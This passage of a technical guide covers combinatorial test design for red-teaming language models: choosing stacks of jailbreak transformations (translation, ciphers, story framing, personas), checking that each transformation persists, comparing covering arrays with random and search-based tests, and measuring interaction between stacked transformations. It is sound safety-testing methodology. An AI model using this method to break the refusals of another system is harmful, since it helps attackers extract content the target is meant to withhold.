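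Choosing the stacks first and then varying the order within each one works better. In the five-slot example, 14 of the 16 tests have two or more transformations. Running those 14 forwards and backwards, and the other two once, takes 30 tests and covers all 57 pairs of transformations in both orders. A tester can also plan the stacks and their order together. IBM's patent *Test planning with order coverage requirements* describes a single test model with one coverage requirement for values and another for their relative order. *Ordered t-way Combinations for Testing State-based Systems* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2023) considers combinations of values whose order matters, for software in which earlier inputs affect how it handles later ones.

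Often a tester can reasonably fix the order by slot. Sometimes only one order works. *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions* (Huang, 2024), for example, allowed some encodings only after word-level changes and put formatting styles last. Order may also matter little when two transformations add separate sentences around the request, as a persona and an output format often do, although a target may still be sensitive to which comes first. Fixing the order is riskiest when both transformations rewrite the request itself, as language and encoding do. Testers can run a few such pairs in both orders first. If the success rates differ by more than chance would explain, the array should include both orders.

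### Rules for combinations that cannot occur

A tester can write most constraints as if–then rules. Suppose the target can't read a rare language in altered characters, and the tester forbids that pair. The pair occurs only in test 12, but deleting test 12 would also lose "rare language with a story" and "altered characters with a story", which appear nowhere else. The tester can recover both by changing the framing from "none" to "story" in tests 4 and 10. With test 12 deleted, the remaining 15 tests cover all 114 permitted pairs. Constraints don't always reduce the number of tests, but Kuhn and colleagues report a similar reduction, from ten tests to nine, when they exclude a web browser that some operating systems don't support.

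The model also needs rules for the order of steps. Kuhn and colleagues describe a laptop system with eight steps, including starting it up, opening an application, running a scan and connecting five devices. These steps can be ordered in 40,320 ways, but the scan can't run before the application is open, and connecting devices in a different order before start-up changes nothing. About 7,000 valid and distinct orders remain. The testers started from a ready-made array of twelve sequences. Where a sequence broke a rule, they swapped adjacent steps or split it into several valid versions, ending with 19 tests.

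Constraints should exclude only what can't work or what the tester has openly decided not to study. Each constraint removes combinations from the total used to calculate coverage. A team that excludes every stack it considers unlikely can report 100% pairwise coverage of a very small test model, so it should list its constraints next to the coverage percentage.

### Pairs that appear in the table but not in the prompt

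Even a permitted combination may never reach the target, a problem software testers call masking. If one setting crashes a program at start-up, the code that depends on the other settings never runs, yet the coverage table counts every combination in that test as covered. Sabancı University's *Combinatorial Interaction Testing* project concludes that those behaviours count as tested only if another test exercises them or someone fixes the error and repeats the run.

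Yılmaz, Dumlu and colleagues therefore propose a stricter criterion in *Reducing masking effects in combinatorial interaction testing* (2014), under which each test case must have a fair chance to test all valid combinations. After each round of testing, their method, also described in *Feedback driven adaptive combinatorial testing*, checks for signs of masking, estimates which settings caused it, and generates a new array for the masked combinations. In trials on two large open-source systems, they found that masking does occur and that the method could work around it.

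Masking is harder to notice in a stack of transformations because nothing crashes. A rewriting model may remove the story that an earlier step added, or replace translated text with English. The target then receives a simpler prompt than the one in the table. If it refuses, the tester may record that it withstood a combination it never received. If it complies, the result should be attributed to whatever was left in the prompt.

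A transformation persists if its effect can still be recognised in the final prompt. Bugnot and colleagues call a prompt "complete" if both transformations persist, and they built a classifier for each transformation to check this. The translation classifier, for example, checks whether the prompt is in a different language from the original request. They labelled 266 combined prompts by hand, and the classifiers agreed with the labels 91.67% of the time on average. Each prompt needs two correct classifications, so about one prompt in six would have at least one error if the errors were independent. The checks were still useful because most pairs that began with character-level obfuscation produced no complete prompts.

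Whether a transformation can be recognized also depends on which model reads the text. A classifier that can't decode a cipher can't detect a story inside it, although the target may be able to decode it. If the last step was a mechanical encoding, a program can reverse it and check the resulting text. Changes written by a model can't be reversed exactly, so the classifier has to judge the text as it is.

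With these checks, the tester can count coverage over persisting combinations only:

persistent t-way coverage = combinations that appear in a test and persist in its final prompt ÷ all permitted combinations

The level "none" also needs checking, because a language model that writes a story around the request may invent an expert narrator. The test then contains a persona even though the persona is set to "none".

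Suppose that altered characters destroy any framing in the five-slot example. Tests 8 and 12 contain both. The table still shows 115 covered pairs, but four of them are missing from the prompts:

- altered characters with a document
- altered characters with a story
- common language with a document
- rare language with a story

Persistent pairwise coverage is therefore 111 of 115 pairs, or 96.5%. The last two missing pairs are absent only because they shared a test with altered characters. Adding a document to test 7 and a story to test 10 restores them without an extra test. The first two can't persist in any stack that runs in this order. The tester can try the reverse order, forbid those pairs, or report them as a gap.

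### Transformations that give a different prompt each time

Because a language model can rewrite the same request differently on every call, Bugnot and colleagues describe each transformation as a probability distribution over prompts. Each call draws one sample from that distribution. In a chain, the second transformation receives one sample from the first and adds its own variation.

A row of the array then stands for a family of prompts, and a pair persists in only some of them. This makes "appears at least once" too weak a criterion. If a pair persists only 1% of the time, 520 requests will still produce at least one prompt that contains it with a probability of over 99%, and the tester would count the pair as covered based on about five prompts. It is better to set a minimum, such as 50 prompts in which each pair persists, and to report how many each pair reached.

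The tester should also save every final prompt. Resending a saved prompt shows how much the target's answers vary, while rerunning the transformations changes the prompt as well. Without the saved text, nobody can separate these two sources of variation or check later whether a surprising refusal came from a garbled rewrite.

### What "every pair" means

How informative full pairwise coverage is depends on how the levels are defined. In the study by Bugnot and colleagues, translation uses a randomly chosen language, so the success rate for "translation with a story" is an average over many languages. That average can hide the fact that one language gets past the target when the others don't.

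Kuhn and colleagues give the usual rule for choosing levels, which is to group values so that replacing one with another from the same group wouldn't change the result. For conventional software, the specification often shows where the groups begin and end. If an access system admits employees from 9 am to 5 pm, any two times within those hours should give the same result. A language model has no specification listing which languages or personas it treats alike, so the first grouping is a guess. The tester can improve it by comparing results within each level. If two languages in the same level have clearly different success rates, they should become separate levels.

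Finer levels cost more, though. The same five slots can have very different sizes:

| Model | Stacks | Pairs | Tests for every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each slot only on or off | 32 | 40 | 6 |
| The 12 transformations above | 432 | 115 | 16 |
| Language slot expanded to 10 levels | 1,080 | 193 | at least 40 |

A tester could truthfully claim 100% pairwise coverage for any of the three. Kuhn and colleagues advise keeping each slot below eight or ten levels where possible. The number of tests stays manageable if only one slot is that large.

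The choice of slots matters as much as the choice of levels. In *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, McHugh (2026) divides prompt injections, which smuggle instructions into a model's input, into seven components by function, such as the innocent-looking document that carries the instruction and the technique that conceals it. He recommends labelling attacks by what the attacker wants to achieve, because many wordings can lead to the same action. This suits his aim of helping analysts compare incidents, but it would be too coarse for a test of refusals, because wording is often what the transformations change.

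His components also show how a reasonable classification can remove pairs from a test. Concealment includes both encoding and switching languages. If a tester made it a single slot with mutually exclusive levels, no test could combine any two of the six language and encoding transformations above. An array of 21 tests could then cover every remaining pair without combining a translation with a cipher.

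## How well covering combinations finds failures

Covering every pair of levels is worth the effort only if single levels and pairs cause most failures. The best evidence for this comes from conventional software, where researchers have counted how many conditions it took to trigger each failure. Far fewer studies have looked at language models, and their results so far are mixed.

### Failures in conventional software

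A programmer can easily introduce a failure that occurs only when two conditions are met together. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, faulty code runs only when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300. A tester who lowers the pressure but leaves the volume at 200 will never run that code. Any test that meets both conditions will run it, whatever the other inputs are.

When NIST took up the question in 1999, nobody had studied how many conditions real failures tend to need. Researchers there and elsewhere have since analysed failures in several kinds of software and recorded how many variables must take particular values to trigger each one. (A variable corresponds to a slot.) The table shows the cumulative percentage of failures:

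| Software | 1 variable | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 | Up to 5 | Up to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| TCAS | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

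In the browser, a single value triggered 29% of failures and a combination of two values triggered another 47%, for a total of 76%. No failure in any of these systems needed more than six variables. The medical devices and network security software were already in use, while the browser, server and database were still in development or beta testing. For TCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance program, researchers planted the errors, so that row is weaker evidence about naturally occurring errors.

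These percentages count each failure once, however serious or common it is. A covering array would catch at least these percentages of failures, because an array built for pairs also contains many larger combinations by chance. The 16-test array for the five-slot library contains 153 of the 387 possible three-way combinations of levels. A failure that needs a randomly chosen three-way combination would therefore have about a 40% chance of showing up in that array.

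Kuhn and colleagues also examined 3,045 denial-of-service vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker make a system unavailable. Of these, 93% needed only one variable, 99% needed at most two, and none needed more than three. They report these vulnerabilities separately because they are all one kind of failure.

### Why the pattern may not carry over

No theorem limits how many conditions a failure can require. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that the percentages level off so quickly because programs rarely check many variables at one branching point. Of 7,685 such checks in aircraft software, 74% involved one variable, 94% at most two, and 98% at most three, though one check involved nineteen.

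Most of the failures in the table needed more variables than would be expected from the branches. The closest match is the NASA database, at 68%, 93% and 98%, whose failures came from bug reports during development. Kuhn and colleagues think testing and use remove the simple failures first, so the remaining ones need more conditions. The same could happen with a language model whose developer has already trained it to refuse the best-known single transformations.

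Complex failures may also be missing from the data because they are hard to find. If every slot has four levels, a particular combination of six levels occurs on average in one of every 4,096 random inputs. A failure that occurs only with that combination could go unnoticed for years, and a study of reported failures would miss it until then.

The explanation based on branches is also a poor fit for language models, since nobody programs a model's refusals as a list of if-statements. Several transformations might each make a refusal slightly less likely, so that any four together break the target but no two do. In that case, the number of transformations combined would matter more than which pairs the test set contains. The software data give testers a reason to try small combinations first, but they can't show that small combinations are enough for a language model.

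### Random tests of the same size

Before building a covering array, a tester should ask whether the same number of random stacks would do as well. According to Kuhn and colleagues, studies that compared the two have reached conflicting results. They mention one comparison in which pairwise tests detected slightly fewer events than random tests of equal number. Their explanation is that the random tests contained more of the larger combinations:

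| Test set | 3-way coverage | 4-way coverage | 5-way coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise covering array | 75.8% | 42.9% | 21.7% |
| Same number of random tests | 73.5% | 49.9% | 30.6% |

Every test contains the same number of four-way combinations, so the array must have repeated more of them. Kuhn and colleagues point out the odd consequence that a program that builds unnecessarily large arrays may find more failures than one that builds compact ones. The extra tests add more four-way and five-way combinations.

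When slots have several levels, the array covers clearly more pairs than random selection does. In the five-slot example, 16 stacks drawn at random from all 432 would cover on average about 76% of the pairs and 34% of the triples, while the array covers 100% and 40%. Random selection would need about 57 stacks to bring the expected number of missing pairs below one.

That is about three and a half times the size of the array, close to what Kuhn and colleagues found across 20 model sizes, with 10 to 25 slots and two to ten levels per slot. On average, random sets needed 3.9 times as many tests as their arrays to cover every pair, 3.8 times as many for triples and 3.2 times as many for quadruples. The ratio for pairs was 2.1 with two levels per slot and 4.7 with ten.

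Those last few percent matter more when the tester hopes to find more failures. If a random set covers 99% of the four-way combinations and the software has one four-way failure, the set has a 99% chance of containing it. With 20 independent failures, the chance of containing all of them is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. The 16 random stacks cover 76% of pairs, so their chance of including all of three failing pairs is about 44%. That is acceptable for a red team that needs one successful attack, but the array is better for a developer who wants a list of every weak pair.

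### Pairwise testing as a default

Even if an array covers pairs with fewer tests than random sampling, pairs may be the wrong target. Kuhn and colleagues say pairwise testing became the usual approach because it is computationally manageable and reasonably effective. Bach and Schroeder objected to that status in 2004, calling pairwise testing "A Best Practice That Isn't" in the title of a conference paper.

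The failure data support the objection. A pairwise array could miss up to 3% of the failures in the medical devices, 24% in the browser, 38% in the network security software and 47% in TCAS. Kuhn and colleagues themselves warn that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% of bugs or more, and consider it insufficient for mission-critical software. They propose increasing the strength. An array of strength 3 would be guaranteed to trigger at least 87% of the failures in every system except TCAS. For the five-slot library, it would require between 48 and 64 stacks instead of 16.

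Even at a higher strength, an array ignores what the tester already knows and gives a mild change the same priority as a severe one. In *M³-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured how much this can matter, though they tested accuracy rather than safety. They asked four open models 1,500 questions about pictures, with both the picture and the question damaged. Five kinds of image damage, such as blur, and five kinds of text damage, such as typing errors, were each applied at four levels of severity. They ran all 400 combinations (20 × 20) on every question, so they could check what any smaller test set would have missed.

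Wan and Wang focused on questions that a model answered correctly in their original form and under each of the 40 single changes. For the two Qwen models, 26–29% of these questions still failed under at least one combination. Fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests failed, so an average would have made the problem look negligible. When Wan and Wang reran the failed tests, about 90% failed again, compared with 0.3–0.6% of matched tests that had passed the first time, so the failures weren't mainly noise.

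They then compared different ways to spend 25 tests per question:

| Choice of 25 combinations | Affected questions found (Qwen models) |
|---|---|
| Pairwise covering arrays | 53–57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65–68% |
| Order learned from other models' failures | about 80% |

The arrays used four slots: the kind of image damage, the strength of the image damage, the kind of text damage and the strength of the text damage. Since there are five kinds of each damage, covering every pair takes at least 25 tests. Putting the strongest changes first also combines every kind of image damage with every kind of text damage exactly once in 25 tests, but it uses full strength each time, whereas the arrays spread their tests over all four strengths. The extra severity helped more in finding affected questions than the additional pairs that the arrays covered.

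Testing only at full strength still misses some failures. Of the questions that passed all 25 full-strength tests, 11–14% failed under some milder combination. One model correctly answered "black" when the only change was the mildest blur to the picture, and again when the only change was moderate character errors in the question. With both changes it answered "brown", although it had passed every full-strength combination for the same question.

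That failure also shows how much "small t" depends on the test model. With four slots, it is a four-way combination because it needs a particular kind and strength of damage in both the picture and the question. With two slots, one for the complete image change and one for the complete text change, the same failure would be a pair, but covering all pairs would require all 400 tests. Putting more into each level makes failures look simpler but increases the number of tests needed to cover the pairs.

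### Coverage and the number of faults found

If coverage is useful, test sets with more of it should generally find more faults. In *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Qin, Cui and colleagues (October 2026) checked this on eight open-source programs, including the text-search tool grep, the web platform Drupal and the Linux kernel. They generated 295,624 test sets of 2 to 50 tests each, some purely at random and others by adaptive random selection, which picks each new test to differ as much as possible from earlier ones. For each set, they compared various measures of quality with the share of known faults it detected.

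Of the single strengths, three-way coverage accounted for the most variation in faults detected, averaging 59% (an R² of 0.59) for both random and adaptive sets. Qin and colleagues explain that pairwise coverage soon reaches 100% and stops distinguishing between sets, while there are so many possible four-way combinations that even good sets cover few of them. A weighted average of coverage at several strengths had a slightly higher R² of 0.60. Measures of how evenly the tests were spread did somewhat worse.

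Individual results varied widely around the average. For one version of the grep model, three-way coverage explained 95% of the variation. For one version of the file-compression tool gzip, it explained 4% with random sets and less than 1% with adaptive ones. A tester with a new program, let alone a language model, could not know in advance which case applied.

The study also has two features that probably make coverage look better. First, the test sets differed in size, and a set of 50 tests will usually cover more combinations and find more faults than a set of five. The study didn't compare coverage with the number of tests alone, so it's unclear how much coverage adds to it. Second, for Drupal, the Linux kernel and the toolkit BusyBox, the researchers took real faults from earlier studies, in which each fault corresponds to certain combinations of settings. A test counted as detecting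 a fault if it contained one of those combinations, so the method itself links coverage to detection.

Qin and colleagues' results support using three-way coverage to compare test sets a tester already has, but they can't show that a covering array finds more faults than a random set of the same size, because the study didn't test any covering arrays.

### Combinatorial tests of language models

The most direct evidence from a language model comes from the multiple-choice experiment that Chandrasekaran and colleagues ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo. On four subjects with 100 questions each, they compared their six orderings of the answer options with all 23 possible rearrangements. A question counted as order-sensitive if the model changed its answer in at least one of them. The six orderings found most of the questions that the 23 found:

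| Subject | Share of order-sensitive questions found by six orderings |
|---|---|
| US foreign policy | 78% |
| College computer science | 88% |
| Business ethics | 90% |
| Algebra | 100% |

This is a large reduction, but six random orderings might have done just as well, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues did not make that comparison. If 6 of the 23 rearrangements change the answer to a question, six random ones will include at least one of them 88% of the time. The chance is over 99% if 12 of the 23 do, and 62% if only 3 do. The perfect result for algebra is particularly weak evidence, because 98% of the algebra questions were order-sensitive and the model answered only 21% correctly in their original order, which is no better than guessing among four options.

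They also counted the questions on which at least half of the rearrangements changed the answer. The six orderings flagged slightly more of these questions than all 23 did, because three changes out of six are easier to reach by chance than twelve out of 23. This doesn't make the six a better test, since they're a subset of the 23.

The six orderings form a sequence covering array for triples, so they would have found every question whose answer depended only on the order of three options. They may have missed some questions because models can prefer certain positions, as several studies cited by Chandrasekaran and colleagues have found. The six orderings don't put every option in every position. Only A or D ever comes second, and only B or C ever comes third, so a model that changes its answer only when option A is third would pass all six. Random changes in the model's answers may also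 explain some of the missed questions, because 23 attempts give it more chances than six to answer differently.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues knew of only two earlier uses of combinatorial testing on language models. Garn and colleagues treated each word of a sentence as a slot and its synonyms as levels, then used a pairwise array to produce versions of the sentence. The versions should mean about the same thing, so a tester can look for inconsistent responses without knowing the correct one. Perko and colleagues used pairwise combinations to vary prompts about medicine and evaluated a model's responses. Both projects show that covering arrays can generate sensible prompts, but neither tried to get a model to answer a request it should refuse.

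As of December 2026, no published safety test seems to use a covering array to choose its jailbreak stacks. The closest is *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026), which used a 4-way combinatorial method as a baseline for its evolutionary search. STELLAR describes a prompt by its content, style and perturbations such as spelling errors. In the safety case study, eight such features formed 5,600 combinations. The evolutionary search starts with 20 random combinations, keeps those that draw the worst responses, and creates new ones by swapping and changing their features.

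Sorokin and colleagues report that STELLAR exposed on average 2.5 times more failures than existing methods across the safety study and two car navigation assistants. That is a good reason to use search when the goal is to collect many failures. But search returns to features that have already produced failures, while a covering array adds tests for combinations that haven't been tried. The number of failing prompts is therefore weak evidence of which method would give the more complete list of failing pairs, even though STELLAR removes nearly identical prompts.

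### Coverage measured inside the model

T-way coverage describes only the prompts. Some researchers instead measure how much of the model's possible internal activity a set of prompts produces, much as software testers measure how much of a program's code their tests run. The simplest version, neuron coverage, is the share of a network's units whose activation exceeds a threshold in at least one test. Related measures count the units that rank among the most active, or the different patterns those units form.

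Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, examined which of these measures are practical for language models. Several require each unit's range of activation over the whole training set, which is impractical to obtain because the internal states for just 8,000 queries took up 5.2 terabytes. The five remaining measures gave clearly different results for normal queries and jailbreaks. A detector based on these differences classified queries correctly 93.61% of the time on average.

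This shows that internal activity contains information about jailbreaks that could help a developer block them. But a test set with higher coverage isn't necessarily more thorough, because harmless prompts on new subjects can also activate new units, which would raise coverage without testing the model's refusals.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, tried to correct this by measuring only activity related to safety. Their method has three steps:

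1. Give the model 100 harmful prompts and record the activity in its middle layers.
2. Use principal component analysis, a standard way to find the main directions in which data vary, to reduce that activity to 64 directions.
3. Measure how strongly each prompt in the test set activates each direction, and calculate coverage from the results.

Three of RACC's six coverage measures treat the directions separately, for example by counting the directions, out of 64, that at least one prompt activates strongly. The other three are based on combinations of directions. One of these, pairwise concept coverage, is the share of all 2,016 pairs of directions that some prompt activates together. It resembles 2-way coverage, except that the pairs are inside the model and nobody chose them in advance.

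Wei and colleagues tested the measures by changing test sets in known ways and checking whether coverage moved in the right direction. They used three open models with about 7 billion parameters each and two collections of harmful prompts, SorryBench and ORBench. Adding harmless prompts to a SorryBench set raised the average of the five neuron measures by 21.56%, but the RACC average by only 0.76%. Adding successful jailbreaks to an ORBench set raised the RACC average by 17.89% and the neuron average by 12.89%. RACC was therefore much less affected by irrelevant prompts and somewhat more responsive to jailbreaks.

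Some results were less convincing. For the Qwen model on SorryBench, ordinary harmful prompts already gave a pairwise concept coverage of 100%, after rounding, so the measure could hardly go any higher. For Vicuna, adding ordinary harmful prompts increased the same measure by 12.71%, more than the 10.43% from adding jailbreaks. The choice of threshold may explain both results, and Wei and colleagues propose a way to set the thresholds automatically.

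RACC can't replace t-way coverage because it measures a different kind of variety. Its score rises when the prompts cover more categories of harm, even if they are all direct requests with no transformation. A set of prompts could therefore score well without containing any translated stories. RACC also requires access to the model's internal states, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have. A developer could use t-way coverage to choose the stacks and RACC to check whether the resulting prompts are redundant.

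### What a coverage figure means

Even a simple coverage percentage needs a definition. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021), in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*, give an example with four tests and four on/off slots. With transformations as the slots, it looks like this:

| Test | Translation | Story | Persona | Table format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
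| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The four tests contain 19 of the 24 pairs of levels, so their 2-way coverage is 79%. Only two of the six pairs of columns contain all four combinations of levels, so counting fully covered pairs of columns instead would give 33%.

It also helps to list the missing combinations. Translation never occurs with a story or a persona, and never without the table format. The story and the persona always occur together, so if test 2 succeeded, nobody could tell which of them was responsible. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker stress that no one can confidently predict how a system will respond to a combination that the tests left out. 95% coverage doesn't mean that a target is 95% safe, because the missing 5% could include the one pair that works on every request.

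Suppose a tester runs the 16 stacks from the five-slot example once on each of 520 requests, and no attempt succeeds. The tester can report that result, and that every pair of the 17 listed levels appeared in at least one stack. If the target always gave the same response to the same prompt, and every pair persisted in every prompt, the tester could also conclude that no single level or pair is enough by itself to break the target on any of those requests. Real targets' responses vary, so a single run supports only a weaker conclusion. In both cases, 234 of the 387 three-way combinations remain untested, as do all other orders of the transformations.

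Suppose the only test to succeed is test 14, which combines mixed languages, a cipher, an unfinished document and an expert persona. The tester then has to work out which of these transformations caused the success. If the unsuccessful results are reliable, the tester can rule out any level or pair that appears in them. That eliminates each of the four transformations on its own, but all six pairs remain possible causes because they appear only in test 14. The success could also require three or all four transformations. A sensible next step would be to run each pair as a separate stack.

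The most important limit is that coverage counts only the levels the tester has listed. If someone publishes a new kind of framing and the tester adds it to the list, it forms 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 14 new pairs with the levels in the other slots. Coverage drops from 115 out of 115 pairs to 115 out of 129, or 89%, although neither the tests nor the target has changed. The new attack would have worked just as well the day before, when the tester could truthfully have reported 100%.

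## How to measure whether transformations add up or reinforce each other

A stack of two transformations can succeed more often than either one alone even if they don't interact, since two changes that each help a little should help more together. To report synergy or antagonism, testers first have to state the success rate they would expect from the stack without interaction. They can predict that rate in several reasonable ways, which can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data.

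### Four predictions for the same stack

Suppose a request succeeds 5% of the time when plain (p₀), 20% with transformation A alone (p_A), 30% with transformation B alone (p_B), and 45% with both (p_AB).

The simplest prediction adds the gains in percentage points. A gains 15 points and B gains 25, so together they should gain 40 and reach 45%:

p_A + p_B − p₀ = 20% + 30% − 5% = 45%

The measured rate is exactly that, so there is no interaction on this scale.

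Pharmacologists often use a different rule, independent action, also called Bliss independence. *An Introduction to Terminology and Methodology of Chemical Synergy* explains it with Bliss's own example of an organism exposed to two poisons that may attack different vital systems. The organism has to survive both, so the two survival rates multiply. *What is synergy?* gives the equivalent formula for the combined effect, y₁ + y₂ − y₁y₂, so individual effects of 20% and 30% give a combined effect of 44%.

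That formula assumes that nothing happens without the drugs, whereas here the plain request already succeeds 5% of the time. *Systems biology approaches for advancing the discovery of effective drug combinations* measures each drug's effect relative to an untreated control, and the same correction works for prompts. Without any transformation, 95% of attempts fail. A reduces this to 80% and B to 70%, so the prediction for both is

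1 − (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B) ÷ (1 − p₀) = 1 − 0.80 × 0.70 ÷ 0.95 = 41%

The measured 45% is 4 points higher, which is slight synergy. (Pharmacology's other main rule, Loewe additivity, needs dose–response curves, and most transformations have no dose.)

A third prediction uses odds, the number of successes per failure. The plain request has odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. A multiplies the odds by 4.75 and B by 8.14. If both factors apply in full, the odds become 0.053 × 4.75 × 8.14 ≈ 2.04, which is a success rate of 67%. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so statisticians call this additivity in log-odds. The measured 45% is far below 67%, so A and B show strong antagonism on this scale.

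The last comparison is with the better of the two parts, B at 30%. The stack beats it by 15 points.

| Prediction | Predicted rate | Measured minus predicted | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive in percentage points | 45% | 0 points | no interaction |
| Independent action | 41% | +4 points | slight synergy |
| Additive in log-odds | 67% | −22 points | antagonism |
| Best part | 30% | +15 points | gain over the best part |

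The first two predictions differ by (p_A − p₀)(p_B − p₀) ÷ (1 − p₀), which is tiny when both transformations are weak. The translation and worked-example prompts that Bugnot and colleagues ran on DeepSeek's model had success rates of 6.2% and 7.7%, so the difference is under half a percentage point. The log-odds prediction can still differ from the other two when both transformations are weak. If the plain request succeeded 1% of the time, the additive prediction would be 13% and the log-odds prediction 35%. A measured rate of 20% would then count as synergy on the additive scale but antagonism on the log-odds scale.

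### Which scale to use

Percentage points suit questions about consequences, such as how many more requests the target will answer if attackers start combining A with B. They also average correctly, because if the gains add up on every request, they add up in the overall rates.

Independent action does not have that property. Suppose half the requests never succeed, while the other half succeed 10% of the time in plain form, 40% with A and 60% with B. The overall rates are again 5%, 20% and 30%. Independent action predicts 73% on the easier half and therefore 37% overall, but applying the formula to the overall rates gives 41%. The stack would look antagonistic by 4 points even if it followed the rule exactly on every request. Independent action is still the natural scale for testing whether two transformations work like two separate chances to get past the target, provided the tester first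 groups requests by difficulty.

Log-odds suit statistical models that predict the success rates of many untested stacks, because their predictions stay between 0% and 100%. Their weakness is that the prediction depends heavily on how often plain requests succeed. If A succeeds 20% of the time and B 30%, the predicted rate for A and B combined is 67% when 26 of 520 plain requests succeed and 98% when only one does. If none succeed, as may happen with a well-defended target, the prediction is undefined unless the tester adds a small correction to the counts. The verdict then depends mostly on a rate that the tester has barely measured.

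A stack's most effective single transformation is the right baseline for deciding whether the stack is worth building. But beating that baseline is weak evidence of synergy, since two helpful transformations should normally do so even if their effects only add up.

Pharmacologists haven't settled on one rule either. For antibiotics, *The many dimensions of combination therapy* finds that Loewe additivity and independent action usually lead to similar conclusions but sometimes diverge for drugs with steep dose–response curves. A tester should choose the scale before seeing the results and publish all four rates, so that readers can calculate the results on other scales.

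### How many requests it takes

An interaction is harder to measure than a simple difference because it combines the errors of four rates. With n independent trials in each of the four cells, the standard error of the percentage-point interaction is

SE = √{[p₀(1 − p₀) + p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) + p_AB(1 − p_AB)] ÷ n}

In the worked example, the sum in square brackets is 0.665. With 520 trials per cell, the standard error is about 3.6 points and the 95% interval extends about 7 points either way, so the estimate of zero is compatible with anything from moderate antagonism to moderate synergy. The gain from A alone has a standard error of only 2.0 points.

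The same data are also consistent with independent action, because the 4-point synergy is only 1.3 standard errors from zero. The log-odds interaction is 3.5 standard errors below zero, so more data would probably not make the scales agree.

To find the number of trials needed to detect an interaction of size δ, with a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting it if it exists), the tester can use

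n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.665 ÷ δ²

Detecting a 5-point interaction takes about 2,100 trials per cell, or 8,400 across the four cells. A 10-point interaction takes about 520 per cell, and a 2-point interaction about 13,000. AdvBench contains only 520 requests, and running each one four times is not the same as running 2,080 different requests.

Testers can reduce these numbers by running the same requests in all four cells, which removes much of the variation caused by some requests being easier than others. For each request, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, they calculate

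d = (result with both) − (result with A) − (result with B) + (plain result)

A request that succeeds only with both transformations has a score d of +1. One that succeeds with A, with B and with both, but not in plain form, has a score of −1. The average of d is the interaction, and its standard error is the standard deviation of d divided by √n. If the results in every pair of cells had a correlation of 0.2, detecting a 5-point interaction would take about 1,700 requests instead of 2,100.

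Pairing also helps when comparing a combination with its best single transformation. McNemar's test uses only the requests on which two conditions gave different results. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, applied it to 164 programming problems, with prompts that varied the output format, persona and urgency. For GPT-4o-mini, they compared the best single change with the worst combination of three. Their rates and odds ratio imply that 22 problems passed only with the single change and 6 only with the combination, and they report a p-value of 0.004. But comparing the best and worst conditions will exaggerate the difference if the researchers chose them after seeing the results. McNemar's test also only tests whether two conditions differ, which can happen without any interaction between the changes.

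### Floors, ceilings and judge errors

Strong transformations can look antagonistic because success rates cannot exceed 100%. If the plain request succeeds 5% of the time, A 80% and B 90%, the additive prediction is 165%. Even if the stack of A and B always worked, the interaction would be −65 points. Jadhav and colleagues left one model, o3-mini, out of their interaction analysis for this reason. It solved only 59.8% of the problems with the plain prompt, and single changes raised that by 20 to 30 points. With three gains of 25 points, the additive prediction would be about 135%.

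At the floor, where single transformations rarely succeed, antagonism is very hard to detect. If A succeeds 2% of the time, B 3% and the plain request never, the additive prediction is 5%, so even a stack that never works falls only 5 percentage points below it. The tester can switch to requests or targets on which the single transformations have moderate success rates, but the result then applies only to those.

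Judge errors that are the same in every cell are fairly harmless on the percentage-point scale. Using the formula from the first section, the false-positive terms cancel out and

measured interaction = (TPR − FPR) × true interaction

With the error rates that Timm and colleagues found for their judge, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate is about 0.74. A true 10-point interaction would therefore appear as 7.4 points, and a true interaction of zero would still appear as zero.

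Judging errors that differ between cells can make transformations appear to interact when they don't. Suppose a judge never counts a failed attack as a success, but recognises 80% of successes in the three simpler cells and only 60% in the combined cell. The rates in the worked example would then appear as 4%, 16%, 24% and 27%. The additive prediction from the first three is 36%, so the stack would seem antagonistic because its measured rate is 9 points lower. Before reporting antagonism, testers should have people check a sample of responses from every cell, especially the combined one. They should also check that both transformations persist in the combined prompt, because a stack in which B erases A will look antagonistic however the target handles prompts that contain both.

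### Screening many pairs

A library of twelve transformations has 132 ordered pairs. If no two transformations interact and the tester checks each pair at the usual 5% significance level, about 132 × 0.05 = 6.6 pairs will still look significant. With a standard error of 3.6 points, the largest of the 132 interaction estimates would typically be around 9 points by chance alone.

One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. Detecting a 5-point interaction at the rates in the worked example then takes about 5,100 trials per cell, or about 745,000 trials across the 132 stacks, the twelve single transformations and the plain request.

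A method that needs fewer trials is to screen all pairs on a small set of requests and retest the ten most promising on new ones. Correcting for ten tests requires about 3,500 trials per cell, and the retest has at most 23 cells, so it needs at most about 81,000 trials in addition to the screening. The retest has to use new requests because selecting the most promising pairs inflates their first results. The screening will still miss some real interactions of 5 points because they are hard to tell from noise.

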